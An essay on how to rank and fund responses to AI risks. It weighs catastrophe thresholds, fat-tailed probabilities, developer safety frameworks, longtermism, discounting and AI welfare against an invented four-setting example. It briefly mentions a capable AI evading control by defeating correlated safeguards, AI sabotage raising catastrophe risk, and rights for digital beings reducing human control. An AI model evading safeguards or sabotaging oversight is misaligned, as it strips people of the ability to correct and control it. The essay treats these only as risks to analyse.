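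| O'Brien and colleagues | More than 100 killed | More than $10 billion |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million killed | More than $100 billion |

A disaster that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm but fall far short of the Delphi study's threshold for a catastrophe. A $150 billion loss would meet the Delphi study's threshold but might not meet OpenAI's. California requires the harm to come from a single incident, which could exclude harm from a chatbot that gave thousands of people bad advice, one at a time.

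A small change in the threshold can have absurd effects. In the example, consumer assistants kill exactly 2,000 people, and the next $10 million would reduce that to 1,960. With a threshold of 2,000 deaths, this grant would cut the chance of catastrophe from 100% to zero and look more than 1,600 times as valuable as the infrastructure grant. The chance would stay at 100% if the threshold were 1,950.

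Checking several thresholds can show whether the choice of threshold matters. Critical infrastructure ranks first at every threshold above 2,000 deaths, up to and including 100,000. People who disagree about whether to set the threshold at 10,000 or 50,000 deaths can therefore still agree on the grant, but not if one of them would set it at 1 million.

### Tiny probabilities

Very large outcomes can dominate a ranking even when they are extremely unlikely. Suppose a disaster that kills 10,000 people has a 1% chance of happening, and each time the death toll rises tenfold, the chance falls only by a factor of five.

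| Deaths | Chance | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 200 |
| 1 million | 0.04% | 400 |
| 10 million | 0.008% | 800 |
| 100 million | 0.0016% | 1,600 |
| 1 billion | 0.00032% | 3,200 |

Just over half of the expected deaths come from the last row, which has a probability of about 1 in 300,000. Nobody can reliably distinguish that probability from 1 in 3 million. The distribution is fat-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme outcome shrinks slowly as the outcome gets larger.

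The economist Martin Weitzman made this a central problem in the economics of climate change. In 2009, he showed that the expected loss from warming can be infinite if uncertainty about warming is fat-tailed and people are as averse to losing nearly everything as economists usually assume. An analyst can avoid an infinite result by capping the worst possible loss, but the recommended spending may then depend mostly on the cap.

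If only people alive today count, AI could cause at most about 8 billion deaths. This limit keeps the expected harm finite, but the estimate is still very sensitive to guesses about extreme outcomes. The average harm in the worst cases has the same weakness. The probability of crossing a threshold is less affected, because a disaster that crosses it counts the same whether it kills 1 million people or 1 billion. This measure becomes difficult to use when the threshold is so high that only an extremely unlikely event could cross it.

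Ignoring every probability below some cut-off can mean ignoring a large total risk, because small risks add up, as they did for the 100 power stations. A funder with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 would ignore a thousand independent 1 in 10,000 risks if they were listed separately, but not if they were combined into a single 9.5% risk.

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas identified a deeper problem. Suppose a programme that is certain to save 1,000 lives can be exchanged for one that is 99% as likely to work but would save ten times as many people. That looks like a good trade, and so does each further trade on the same terms. But after 1,000 such trades, the chance of saving anybody is about 1 in 23,000.

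Anyone who always accepts a slightly lower chance of success in return for a vastly larger benefit eventually gives up a certain good for a tiny chance of an enormous one, which Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. Refusing such a trade at some point is timid, because it gives up a vast gain to avoid a small added risk. The only other option is to deny that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. They find all three options hard to accept.

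The paradox is weaker when the number of lives is limited. Seven trades are enough to go from 1,000 lives to 10 billion, which is more than the current world population, and the chance of success is still 93%. The longer chain involves far more lives than exist today, so it matters mainly to people who count very large numbers of future lives.

An ordinary funder faces a milder version of this problem. The next $10 million for agents inside AI companies has a 1 in 200,000 chance of preventing the disaster. The grant still deserves consideration, since many small contributions together might lower the risk substantially. It is harder to know whether the estimate is meaningful. Engineers often estimate the chance of a rare accident from the more common failures that would have to happen together. If a disaster requires five independent safeguards to fail, and each fails one time in ten, its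 probability is 1 in 100,000. This method works poorly for a capable AI system that is trying to evade control, because whatever lets it defeat one safeguard may help it defeat the rest. Someone who doesn't trust any of the probabilities could use a rule that doesn't need them, such as minimax regret.

### How AI developers use thresholds

Most AI developers set capability thresholds rather than limits on the probability of harm. A capability threshold describes an ability that triggers extra safety measures if a model has it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises this approach because a capability shows that a harm is possible without showing how likely it is. The likelihood also depends on things outside the model, such as who wants to cause the harm and what defences they would face.

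Koessler and colleagues recommend using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that does a given amount of damage. It would then work out which capabilities, with which safeguards, would push the risk above that limit. Because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable, the company would mostly rely on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions.

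OpenAI has only part of this structure. Its Preparedness Framework covers dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The main categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework defines severe harm, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave it only 16% for setting a risk tolerance, partly because OpenAI did not explicitly link its capability thresholds to that definition.

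OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating means that Astra crossed a capability threshold, but it doesn't estimate the probability of harm.

A "Critical" rating also doesn't mean that OpenAI will withhold a model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported in November that the company had released another model with that rating to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious Firefox vulnerabilities, so withholding it would also have had a downside. Whether the release was worthwhile depends on how many attacks it will prevent and how many it will make possible,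 and the rating measures neither. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds.

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in July 2026 defines catastrophic risk without numbers. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". One capability threshold covers help with novel chemical or biological weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Another covers AI systems whose sabotage could plausibly cause a permanent and substantial rise in the chance that a global catastrophe happens later. This second threshold comes close to ranking by the probability of catastrophe, although Anthropic doesn't say how large an increase is substantial.

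Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones might set the pace.

This argument about the counterfactual could be correct for one company in a particular race, but every company can make it. If five developers each decide that pausing alone would be pointless, the total risk stays high even if all five would prefer to slow down together. Anthropic has promised stricter measures if it can be confident that its competitors are taking them too. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says it is better to be honest about such constraints than to retain commitments the company wouldn't follow, but warns that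 other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also leaves much of the decision to companies. Signatories must define risk levels for each systemic risk they identify, mainly in terms of model capabilities. They must also explain how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, and allow a safety margin. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published to show how the company's practices fit the new laws, uses "systemic" to cover both the EU's systemic risks and California's catastrophic ones. In aviation, by contrast, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the limit and manufacturers must show that they meet it. Koessler and colleagues also consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting AI risk thresholds.

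Many developers also measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with some baseline, and they choose different baselines. Suppose each new model makes a biological attack 5% more likely than the previous one did. Each release might look acceptable by itself, but after 15 releases the risk would have doubled.

### Would a 10% chance of catastrophe be intolerable?

Saeri and colleagues write that many risk-governance frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". In their conclusion, they write "most" instead of "many". They cite an American dam-safety framework and a paper on the US Army Corps of Engineers' guidelines for tolerable risk, which is not much support for a claim about most frameworks. MIT Sloan's press release goes further and describes the risks as "far above standard tolerability thresholds".

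The study uses 10% only as a reference line, but 10% can still be intolerable, since a round number chosen for convenience can be well above any reasonable limit. But the comparison with other industries depends on what their limits apply to.

The American limit on core damage applies to each reactor. If 400 reactors each had exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year, there would be an 18% chance of at least one accident in five years. The Delphi estimates cover all AI systems worldwide, so an estimate of 10% doesn't by itself show that AI exceeds nuclear standards. The better reason for concern is the size of the harm, because core damage rarely kills anyone, let alone a million people.

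The result also depends on whether the limit is for individual or societal risk. A 10% chance over five years is about 2% per year. If the catastrophe killed 1 million people, spread evenly across a world population of 8 billion, each person's risk would be 2.6 in a million per year. That is in the middle band of the British nuclear limits, well below the "unacceptable" level. If all the deaths were in one country of 10 million people, each resident's risk would be about 20 times that level.

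The claim is weakest for financial losses. A single hurricane can cause more than $100 billion of damage, and limits on deaths do not apply to such a loss. The Delphi study counted all kinds of catastrophe together, so nobody can tell how much of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities refers to mass deaths.

The claim is much stronger for mass deaths, and it doesn't depend on the 10% figure. Even if the chance of an AI disaster killing a million people were only 1% over five years, the yearly chance would be about 20 times the core-damage limit for a reactor, and the disaster would be far deadlier than core damage. It is hard to imagine a regulator knowingly allowing an industry to impose that risk.

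However, a limit low enough to reflect this would do little to help set priorities. Even with additional mitigations, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. All 24 would exceed a 1% limit, so a funder would still have to decide which to work on first.

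## Whose harm counts and over what period

The figures for the four settings in the invented example cover only deaths over five years among people alive today. Two funders who agree on every probability can still disagree about how to spend the next $10 million if one also counts people not yet born, animals or AI systems.

### Counting future people

Suppose the disaster involving agents inside AI companies, if it happens, has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone instead of 10 million people. The disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, so the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million. Spending the next $10 million reduces that chance by 0.5%, or 1 in 2 billion.

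If extinction would cost N lives, the grant saves an average of N ÷ 2 billion lives in addition to the 50 deaths it already averts. The grant for clinical advice averts 100 deaths, so the two are equal when

50 + N ÷ 2,000,000,000 = 100

The break-even value of N is therefore 100 billion.

| Lives that extinction would cost | Extra lives saved | Total for agents inside AI companies | Total for clinical advice |
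|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion (everyone alive now) | 4 | 54 | 100 |
| 100 billion | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 trillion | 500 | 550 | 100 |

A funder who counts only people alive today should still choose clinical advice. The two options tie if extinction would mean losing 8 billion present lives and 92 billion future ones. At 100 million births a year, somewhat below the current number, it would take 920 years for 92 billion people to be born. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, so someone who counts all future people equally could easily expect more than 92 billion.

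If the disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in extinction, 2 billion future people would be enough for a tie, so the previous section's doubts about tiny probabilities apply here too.

People who agree on the probability can still disagree about whether the missing lives are a harm, because the 92 billion are people who would never be born, not people who would die. Some philosophers hold that an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists at some point. On that view, extinction counts as 8 billion deaths, and clinical advice ranks first however long humanity might have lasted. Future generations can still matter on that view, because permanent authoritarian rule or a ruined environment would harm people who are born later. A longer time period would therefore increase the total counted for power centralisation and environmental harm, but not for extinction.

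The calculation also assumes that the population recovers from anything short of extinction, so 100 deaths in hospitals would not affect how many people are alive in 500 years. The result would change if each death also removed that person's descendants. With 100 billion lives at stake, each of the 8 billion people alive now would account for 12.5 of them. The clinical grant would save 1,250 lives and the grant for company agents 675, and the clinical grant would rank first however many future people the funder counted. This probably exaggerates the gain for clinical advice, because many hospital patients are too old to have more children.

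### Discounting

Discounting means giving a harm less weight the later it happens. With an annual discount rate r, a harm t years from now has this weight:

weight = 1 ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life lost in 100 years counts for 37% of a life lost today, and a life lost in 500 years counts for 0.7%. Suppose extinction would prevent 100 million births a year for 1,000 years, or 100 billion in all. Discounted at 1%, those births count as 10 billion. The extra benefit from future people falls from 50 lives to 5, and clinical advice ranks above agents inside AI companies, by 100 lives to 59.

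Discounting future harms moves immediate ones, such as fraud and bad medical advice, up a ranking and moves extinction and slow harms, such as environmental damage, down. Economists have good reason to discount future money, since people can invest the money they have now and an extra dollar will probably matter less to richer descendants. Those reasons don't apply to deaths. A death in 2126 is as bad for the person who dies as a death in 2026, so giving it less weight needs some other justification.

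One justification for giving less weight to future people is that they may never exist. If something else is likely to destroy humanity within a few centuries, preventing one cause of extinction now saves fewer lives than it seems to.

### High background risk

The philosopher David Thorstad has used this point to challenge the priority given to existential risk. In a simple version of his argument, every century has the same value v, and humanity has the same chance r of dying out in each one. If humanity is certain to survive this century, the expected value of its future is v ÷ r. Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains r × (v ÷ r) = v, the value of a single century. In this model, someone who puts the risk at 20% a century should value removing this century's risk no more than someone who puts it at 1%.

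Most projects remove only a small, fixed amount of risk, such as the 1 in 2 billion chance in the example, and they are worth less when the risk in every century is higher. Suppose each century brings 10 billion births. With a 20% risk in every century, surviving this one leads to 50 billion future people on average, and the grant for company agents saves 79 lives in total. With a 1% risk, the figures are 1 trillion people and 554 lives. Clinical advice is therefore the better choice for funding if the risk is above about 11% a century, and work on the company agents is better if it is lower.

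Published estimates fall on both sides of that figure. The philosopher William MacAskill quotes several in his post *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, including a 1% chance of extinction this century from a survey of superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and a 16% chance of some existential catastrophe from the philosopher Toby Ord. These two estimates cover different outcomes, and neither implies that the risk will be the same in later centuries.

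Thorstad's conclusion depends on the risk staying high. Many people who want to prioritise extinction believe in a "time of perils", a short dangerous period after which the risk falls to almost nothing. If the risk fell to 0.1% per century after this one, the grant for company agents would save about 5,000 lives in the example and easily rank first. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a blog post, Thorstad judges this hypothesis implausible to begin with and says that its supporters have not offered enough evidence for it. Placing the burden of proof on them seems fair, since a very large future depends on their claim. But a constant risk for thousands of years is also an assumption, and nobody has observed a civilisation over a long enough period to test either one.

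*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* replies that humanity could achieve immense value before it dies out. That is correct, and even the pessimist in the example expects 50 billion future people. By that pessimist's estimates, the clinical grant still does more good, because a large future doesn't guarantee that a particular grant does much to protect it.

If Thorstad is right, the case for ranking misaligned AI and engineered pandemics above present harms is much weaker. Work that permanently lowered the risk in later centuries would keep its value, since it would make the expected future longer.

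### Putting existential catastrophe first

In a 2013 article on existential risk, Nick Bostrom proposed that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He called this rule maxipok.

Under maxipok, the next $10 million would go to agents inside AI companies, the only one of the four settings with a chance of extinction. Saving 100 patients would count only if it affected humanity's long-term survival. Misaligned AI and weapons would rise in the ranking of risk areas, while fraud and privacy violations would fall close to the bottom. Power centralisation could also rank near the top, because a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe.

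The rule works best if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or almost worthless, because then the only thing worth changing is which group the future falls into. Bostrom acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously between those extremes.

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that futures in which humanity survives probably vary in value. They imagine a world where terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would lower the chance of extinction this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control and lost diversity. Under Maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, the government is the better choice. But if the future without it is worth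 100 when humanity survives, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

Their general formula separates the two effects:

change in expected value = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript x refers to the action and b to the baseline of doing nothing useful. The world government gains 1 from the first term, which is the only one that counts under maxipok, and loses 5 from the second.

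A defender of maxipok could argue that any decent civilisation would eventually discover what is valuable and pursue it, so a 5% loss would not last. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it to keep his existing goals. This is a strong objection to the idea that every surviving civilisation ends up equally good, but it doesn't show how often a loss as small as 5% would last for thousands of years. Their case against maxipok needs at least some such losses to last.

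They expect several decisions this century to have permanent effects, including how countries share power over advanced AI and what legal rights digital beings receive. Among other measures, they propose that major treaties on these matters expire unless governments renew them.

Bostrom also described maxipok as at best a rule of thumb. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the argument, pointed this out and suggested that the argument's real target is the stronger claim that almost everyone trying to do good impartially should use the rule as a guide. A funder who agrees may still want to know when the rule fails. The world government example shows one such case, in which an action lowers the chance of catastrophe but makes the surviving future worse by enough to outweigh that benefit.

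### Making surviving futures better

In *Better Futures*, a series of essays, MacAskill argues for giving comparable priority to the quality of the future. His basic model multiplies two numbers:

expected value = S × F

S is the chance that humanity avoids a near-worthless future in the near term. F is the value of the future if humanity does, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

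*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with S at 80% and F at 10%, which MacAskill says are close to his own views. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2%, of the value of the best feasible future. Raising F to 100% would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good as guaranteeing survival.

The ratio between the two problems is S(1 − F) ÷ [(1 − S)F], so they are equally large when S and F are equal. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of surviving (S = 0.1) and that a surviving civilisation would achieve half of what is possible (F = 0.5) would consider survival the larger problem by a factor of nine. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails for people who think doom is very likely.

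The result depends mostly on the low value of F, which rests on a moral judgment. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion very happy people, with little suffering and a restored natural world. Many people would say this future has most of the value any future could have. If F were 90% for that reason, survival would be more than twice as large a problem as flourishing, even if the chance of survival stayed at 80%. MacAskill thinks the best futures could be far better than this utopia, perhaps exceeding it by much more than it exceeds today's world.

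If one problem is 36 times as large as another, the next dollar spent on it won't necessarily do 36 times as much good. MacAskill suspects that improving the future is harder than preventing catastrophe, and he calls this the strongest argument against his view. He therefore puts the two kinds of work "in the same ballpark" without ranking either first. *The case for trying to make good futures better*, a February 2026 reply, goes further and claims that improving good futures is the better use of additional effort. It was written by someone who works for Forethought, the research organisation that published the series.

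A high background risk of extinction is no reason to prioritize saving the future over improving it, or the reverse. If humanity will probably die out in a few centuries anyway, both become less valuable in the same proportion.

Under this objective, power centralisation and questions about which values people build into AI systems rank higher. MacAskill's *Better Futures* also covers AI rights, the governance of space and better collective decision-making. Risks that would kill many people without changing the direction of civilisation rank lower, although such a disaster could still do long-term damage by weakening institutions or starting a war.

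In April, Tremlett (2026) used *Better Futures Highlight Week* to invite questions about the series. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a reader asked why anyone should aim for a nearly ideal future if, according to the series, it is so hard to reach. The reader preferred steady improvements that would leave society in a good position even if it never got close to the ideal.

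Moorhouse, who co-wrote two of the essays, replied that raising the chance of a great future is a heuristic for increasing expected value. He agreed that a gamble could be a mistake, for example if it centralised power in the hope that the people in charge would choose well. He also hoped that pursuing a great future and improving an ordinary one would usually require similar work, since preventing concentrated power helps with both. The reader answered that the two goals can sometimes conflict. A funder would need to examine a specific intervention to find out whether Moorhouse or the reader is right, and the arithmetic above doesn't include one.

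Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Moorhouse also said that it rarely determines which topics he thinks Forethought should study, because most of them could matter enormously within our lifetimes. For those topics, the dispute about how much weight to give future people may matter more for how much to spend than for what to fund.

### Priority for the worst off

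Prioritarianism gives extra weight to harm to people who are already badly off. This weighting can change a ranking even if no future people are added to the count.

Suppose a critical infrastructure failure would mostly kill poor people, who have no generators or private wells, while the patients who receive AI clinical advice are mostly well off. As with the extra weight for disaster deaths in the previous section, a funder who counted the poorer victims' deaths more than 1.67 times as heavily would rank infrastructure first. The same funder would keep clinical advice first if the patients were using a chatbot because they could not afford a doctor. To apply this objective, the funder therefore needs to know who the victims are as well as how many would die.

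Financial losses need a similar adjustment, even if we give no extra weight to people who are worse off. Losing $100 takes 5% of the annual income of someone earning $2,000 and 0.25% of the income of someone earning $40,000, so it usually hurts the first person more. The financial scale in the Delphi study counts only dollars, so $1 million stolen from poor pensioners has the same severity as $1 million lost by a bank. Prioritarians would correct for this difference and then add extra weight, because they think the same amount of suffering matters more when the person has a worse life.

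Fraud against poor people, discrimination and unemployment tend to rank higher under this objective, and extinction may rank lower relative to them. If economic growth continues, most future people will be richer than people today, so their losses would carry less weight. Their losses would carry more weight if a dictatorship or environmental collapse left later generations worse off than people today.

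The experts consulted by Saeri and colleagues named AI users and the general public as most vulnerable to AI risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for preventing harm to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and other rule-makers. These answers help decide who should pay for safety, but the two vulnerable groups are too broad for a prioritarian ranking because each includes both rich and poor people.

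### Preventing extreme suffering

Other views prioritise preventing the most intense or widespread suffering. A risk of suffering on an astronomical scale is called an s-risk. Examples include a permanent regime that tortures its opponents and a civilisation that creates vast numbers of suffering digital minds.

The strength of this priority can change whether survival looks good. Suppose that, if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of one full of suffering. Two people value the good future at +10, but the first values the bad one at −10 and the second at −100. The expected value of survival is then +8 for the first person and −1 for the second.

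For the second person, work that only prevents extinction has a slightly negative value, while moving one percentage point of probability from the bad future to the good one is worth 1.1. They would therefore rank dictatorship and the mistreatment of digital minds above the risk of extinction. This doesn't mean they should want humanity to die out, because a small change in the guesses would make the value of survival positive again, extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time, and most moral views forbid mass killing regardless of the total value.

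A commenter on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* argued that improving the future is a safer objective than survival. MacAskill agreed with the main point and added that worlds that need saving from catastrophe may be worse than average, for example because they are at war, so saving them may preserve a worse future. But he reported the counterargument that any particular attempt to improve the future could go wrong.

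MacAskill's essays mostly leave out futures that are worse than nothing. Moorhouse told readers that this was to keep the argument focused, and that he and MacAskill did not think such futures very unlikely. MacAskill writes that s-risks might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and on how much anyone can do about these risks.

### AI systems and animals

Participants in these debates often expect most future minds to be digital. MacAskill points out that the sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and digital beings could use much more of it than animals can. If such beings can suffer, their treatment could matter more than everything that happens to humans. One participant in the forum debate *Discussion Thread* warned that the future could be very bad if people treat digital minds as they now treat livestock. These arguments depend on AI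 systems being able to have experiences, and nobody knows whether they can.

A funder can still work out how likely it would need to be that AI systems can be harmed for protecting them to compete with other spending. Suppose $10 million could prevent the mistreatment of 1 million AI systems. This would match the 100 deaths averted in clinical advice if there were a 1% chance that the systems could be harmed and the harm to each were 1% as bad as a human death. The funder would also need to decide what counts as one AI system. A single model may run as millions of copies, and each copy may hold many conversations, so the number of possible victims could differ by a factor of a million depending on which of these the funder counts.

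Saeri and colleagues asked their experts about the risk to AI welfare but left the result out of the figure that compares the severity of the risks. None of the ten kinds of harm on the severity scale included harm to AI systems. Experts were instructed to rate this risk using the column for human and civil rights, adjusting it where appropriate, and several said their ratings reflected confusion about how to do this. The result would have been hard to interpret, so leaving it out was reasonable, and its absence is not evidence that AI welfare matters less than the risks in the figure.

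The five-year period would have made a low rating more likely anyway, because someone could expect very serious harm to AI systems in 2050 and almost none by 2030.

If AI welfare counts, some measures to protect people could do harm, since restricting or retraining an AI system might harm it. Giving AI systems legal rights could reduce human control. A commenter on MacAskill's post worried that digital beings with rights would quickly outnumber and disempower humans, while another argued that a world of happy digital beings would still be a flourishing one. The two commenters would rank loss of human control very differently, even if they agreed on how likely it was.

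The Delphi study's severity scale did not directly include animals either. Farms often depend on electric ventilation, so a long power failure can kill animals in large numbers. Suppose the infrastructure disaster in the example would also kill 1 billion farm animals. The next $10 million lowers the chance of that disaster by 0.06 percentage points, saving an average of 600,000 animals. Infrastructure would then rank above clinical advice if an animal's death counted for more than 1/15,000 as much as a human's. Farmers would soon have slaughtered many of the animals anyway, so these deaths would carry little weight for someone who cared about length of life. Someone concerned with suffering would compare a slow death in an overheated shed with death in a slaughterhouse.

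### Should AI safety mean preventing catastrophes?

The choice of who and what to count also affects which work people accept as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to the common practice of limiting the field to catastrophes from future systems. They would include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so work on bias, privacy and misinformation would be weighed on its merits against work on extinction.

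Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a field restricted to catastrophes would be worse at reducing harm. It would rule out some useful projects and exclude experts on present harms from political discussions. Work on present harms also overlaps with work on catastrophes. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training data, so a remedy for one may help with the other. Existing systems are also easier to study, and researchers can check whether a remedy works on them. But in a field devoted to future catastrophes, researchers who study existing systems have to explain why their results would apply to systems that don't exist yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear that this favours people who already accept the field's priorities. They also worry that companies could talk about distant disasters while resisting effective regulation.

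One objection is that catastrophes would then get less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that catastrophes would lose only their automatic priority. Preventing them would still come first if that reduced the most harm, though Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that it does not.

Their case against automatic priority is convincing for anyone who wants to minimise total harm, but it depends on reviewers being able to compare the projects' merits. As Goldstein warned about environmental risks, reviewers may favour what they can already measure, such as a reduction in bias, over a small cut in the chance of extinction. A separate budget for catastrophes could correct for that, but it would also protect some projects that should lose to better ones.

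A broad definition of AI safety also doesn't settle the ranking. Of two funders who accept it, one who counts 8 billion people could choose clinical advice, while one who counts a trillion could choose agents inside AI companies. Some of MacAskill's priorities might not qualify as AI safety at all. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude work that aims only to promote human flourishing, so a project that made a good future much better without preventing any harm would need funding from another budget.

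## Comparing deployment settings

The same AI model can be harmless in one place and deadly in another. If it invents a fact for somebody planning a holiday, the traveller may turn up at a closed museum. If it invents a fact about a drug, a patient may die. Breaking a setting's expected harm into four factors shows where the difference comes from:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × share of failures that nobody catches in time × harm per uncaught failure

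The table below applies this to the invented example. In it, all four settings use the same model, which makes one serious error in every 10,000 uses. The other new figures are also made up, and they give the same expected deaths as before. In the last two rows, a "use" is one action by an agent.

| Deployment setting | Uses in five years | Serious errors | Share uncaught | Deaths per uncaught error | Expected deaths |
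|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer assistants | 100 billion | 10 million | 20% | 0.001 | 2,000 |
| Clinical advice | 100 million | 10,000 | 25% | 0.2 | 500 |
| Critical infrastructure | 10 million | 1,000 | 0.003% | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| Agents inside AI companies | 100 million | 10,000 | 0.00001% | 10 million | 10,000 |

Consumer assistants cause four times as many deaths as clinical advice, but only because people use them 1,000 times as often. Each use of clinical advice carries 250 times the risk of death. A health ministry comparing national problems needs the totals, while a hospital deciding whether to let the model answer one more kind of question needs the risk per use.

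The breakdown also shows several ways to reduce the same harm. In clinical advice, the next $10 million might pay for pharmacists to check more of the model's answers, which would lower the share of uncaught errors from 25% to 20%. That would prevent a fifth of the deaths, or 100, which is the figure assumed throughout the example. Halving the model's error rate would prevent 250 deaths, but a hospital can't do that by itself.

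Some of these numbers are much easier to measure than others. A hospital can review a sample of cases to find out how often its staff miss an error. The table's estimate for agents inside AI companies is based on the assumption that one in 10 million serious errors slips through and causes a disaster. If the rate were one in a million, the expected deaths would be 100,000 instead of 10,000, and no company could run enough tests to tell which rate is right.

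The factors can also affect one another. If a new model makes half as many errors, but doctors trust it so much that they miss 50% of its errors instead of 25%, the number of deaths stays at 500.

### Which sectors experts consider most vulnerable

In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues compared settings only at the level of whole sectors, asking experts to rate how vulnerable 14 sectors of the economy were to each of the 24 risks on a scale from 1 to 5. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, divides vulnerability into exposure and sensitivity. Exposure is how much people, operations and assets interact with AI or depend on it. Sensitivity is how much harm they would suffer if something went wrong. These correspond roughly to the number of uses and the harm per failure. The definition doesn't include how often the AI fails or how well a sector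 catches failures, although some experts may have considered both.

Information, finance and national security came out as the most vulnerable sectors. The table shows where some of the ratings were highest and lowest.

| Sector | Typical rating | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 4 to 5 | Disinformation, loss of privacy |
| National security | 4 to 5 | Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
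| Finance and insurance | Similarly high | Fraud, attacks on AI systems, failures of AI systems |
| Health care | 4 | Loss of privacy, discrimination, overreliance |
| Hotels and food, farming and manufacturing, arts and entertainment | 2 to 3 | Discrimination, job losses |

The ratings in the first four rows are for the risks listed, and each sector scored lower on some other risks. Experts agreed most about the sectors at the top and bottom. Saeri and colleagues attribute the greater disagreement about those in between to uncertainty about how adopting AI will affect those industries.

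The sectors are too broad to represent deployment settings. Power and water companies share a category with shops and warehouses, so the study has no separate rating for critical infrastructure. Technology research labs are grouped with biotech companies, and no sector covers only an AI company's internal use of its own agents. Only clinical advice fits fairly well into one sector, health care, though that sector also includes childcare and welfare services.

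Averaging over 24 risks can also hide a severe weakness. A sector that scored 5 on the two most dangerous risks and 3 on the other 22 would average 3.2, lower than a sector that scored 4 on every risk, although a disaster might be more likely in the first sector.

In Burnham's interview, Peter Slattery stresses that the three leading sectors are vulnerable in different ways. In the information sector, the concern is what people can believe, while in finance it is fraud, market manipulation and failures that spread to the wider economy. MIT emphasises that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI becomes part of important decisions. Both can be true, but the overlap matters more to a funder because a remedy for a shared risk may protect several sectors at once.

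### Why a vulnerable sector may not be the best place to spend

Saeri and colleagues conclude that "targeted safeguards and resilience measures are most needed" in the vulnerable sectors. The ratings support this if "needed" means that the danger there is large. They don't show that money would achieve the most there, because the experts did not rate how easily anyone could reduce a sector's vulnerability.

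As with clinical advice in the example, spending on a smaller problem can achieve more than spending the same amount on a larger one. For example, banks might already have bought every cheap protection, while hotels have bought none.

The best place to prevent a harm may also be outside the sector that suffers it. When criminals use a cloned voice to trick a bank's customers, the loss occurs in finance, but a telephone company may be able to block the calls more cheaply than the bank can detect the payments. A funder who gave money only to banks would miss this option.

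A low rating can be a reason to act early. Farming and hospitality score low partly because they use little AI so far. Setting standards before thousands of companies in these sectors buy AI systems may cost less than replacing the systems later.

### Who can reduce the harm and who suffers it

According to the experts' ratings, the people whom AI may harm are often not those most responsible for preventing that harm. Members of the public affected by AI typically scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability but 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models, governments and other rule-makers scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Companies that provide computing power and data scored only 2 for vulnerability to most of the risks.

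MIT points out that such a gap is normal. Passengers die in plane crashes, but engineers, manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing them. Aviation deals with the gap through compulsory standards, inspections and lawsuits, but equivalents for AI are new or missing. Without them, a developer that slows down to make its model safer bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

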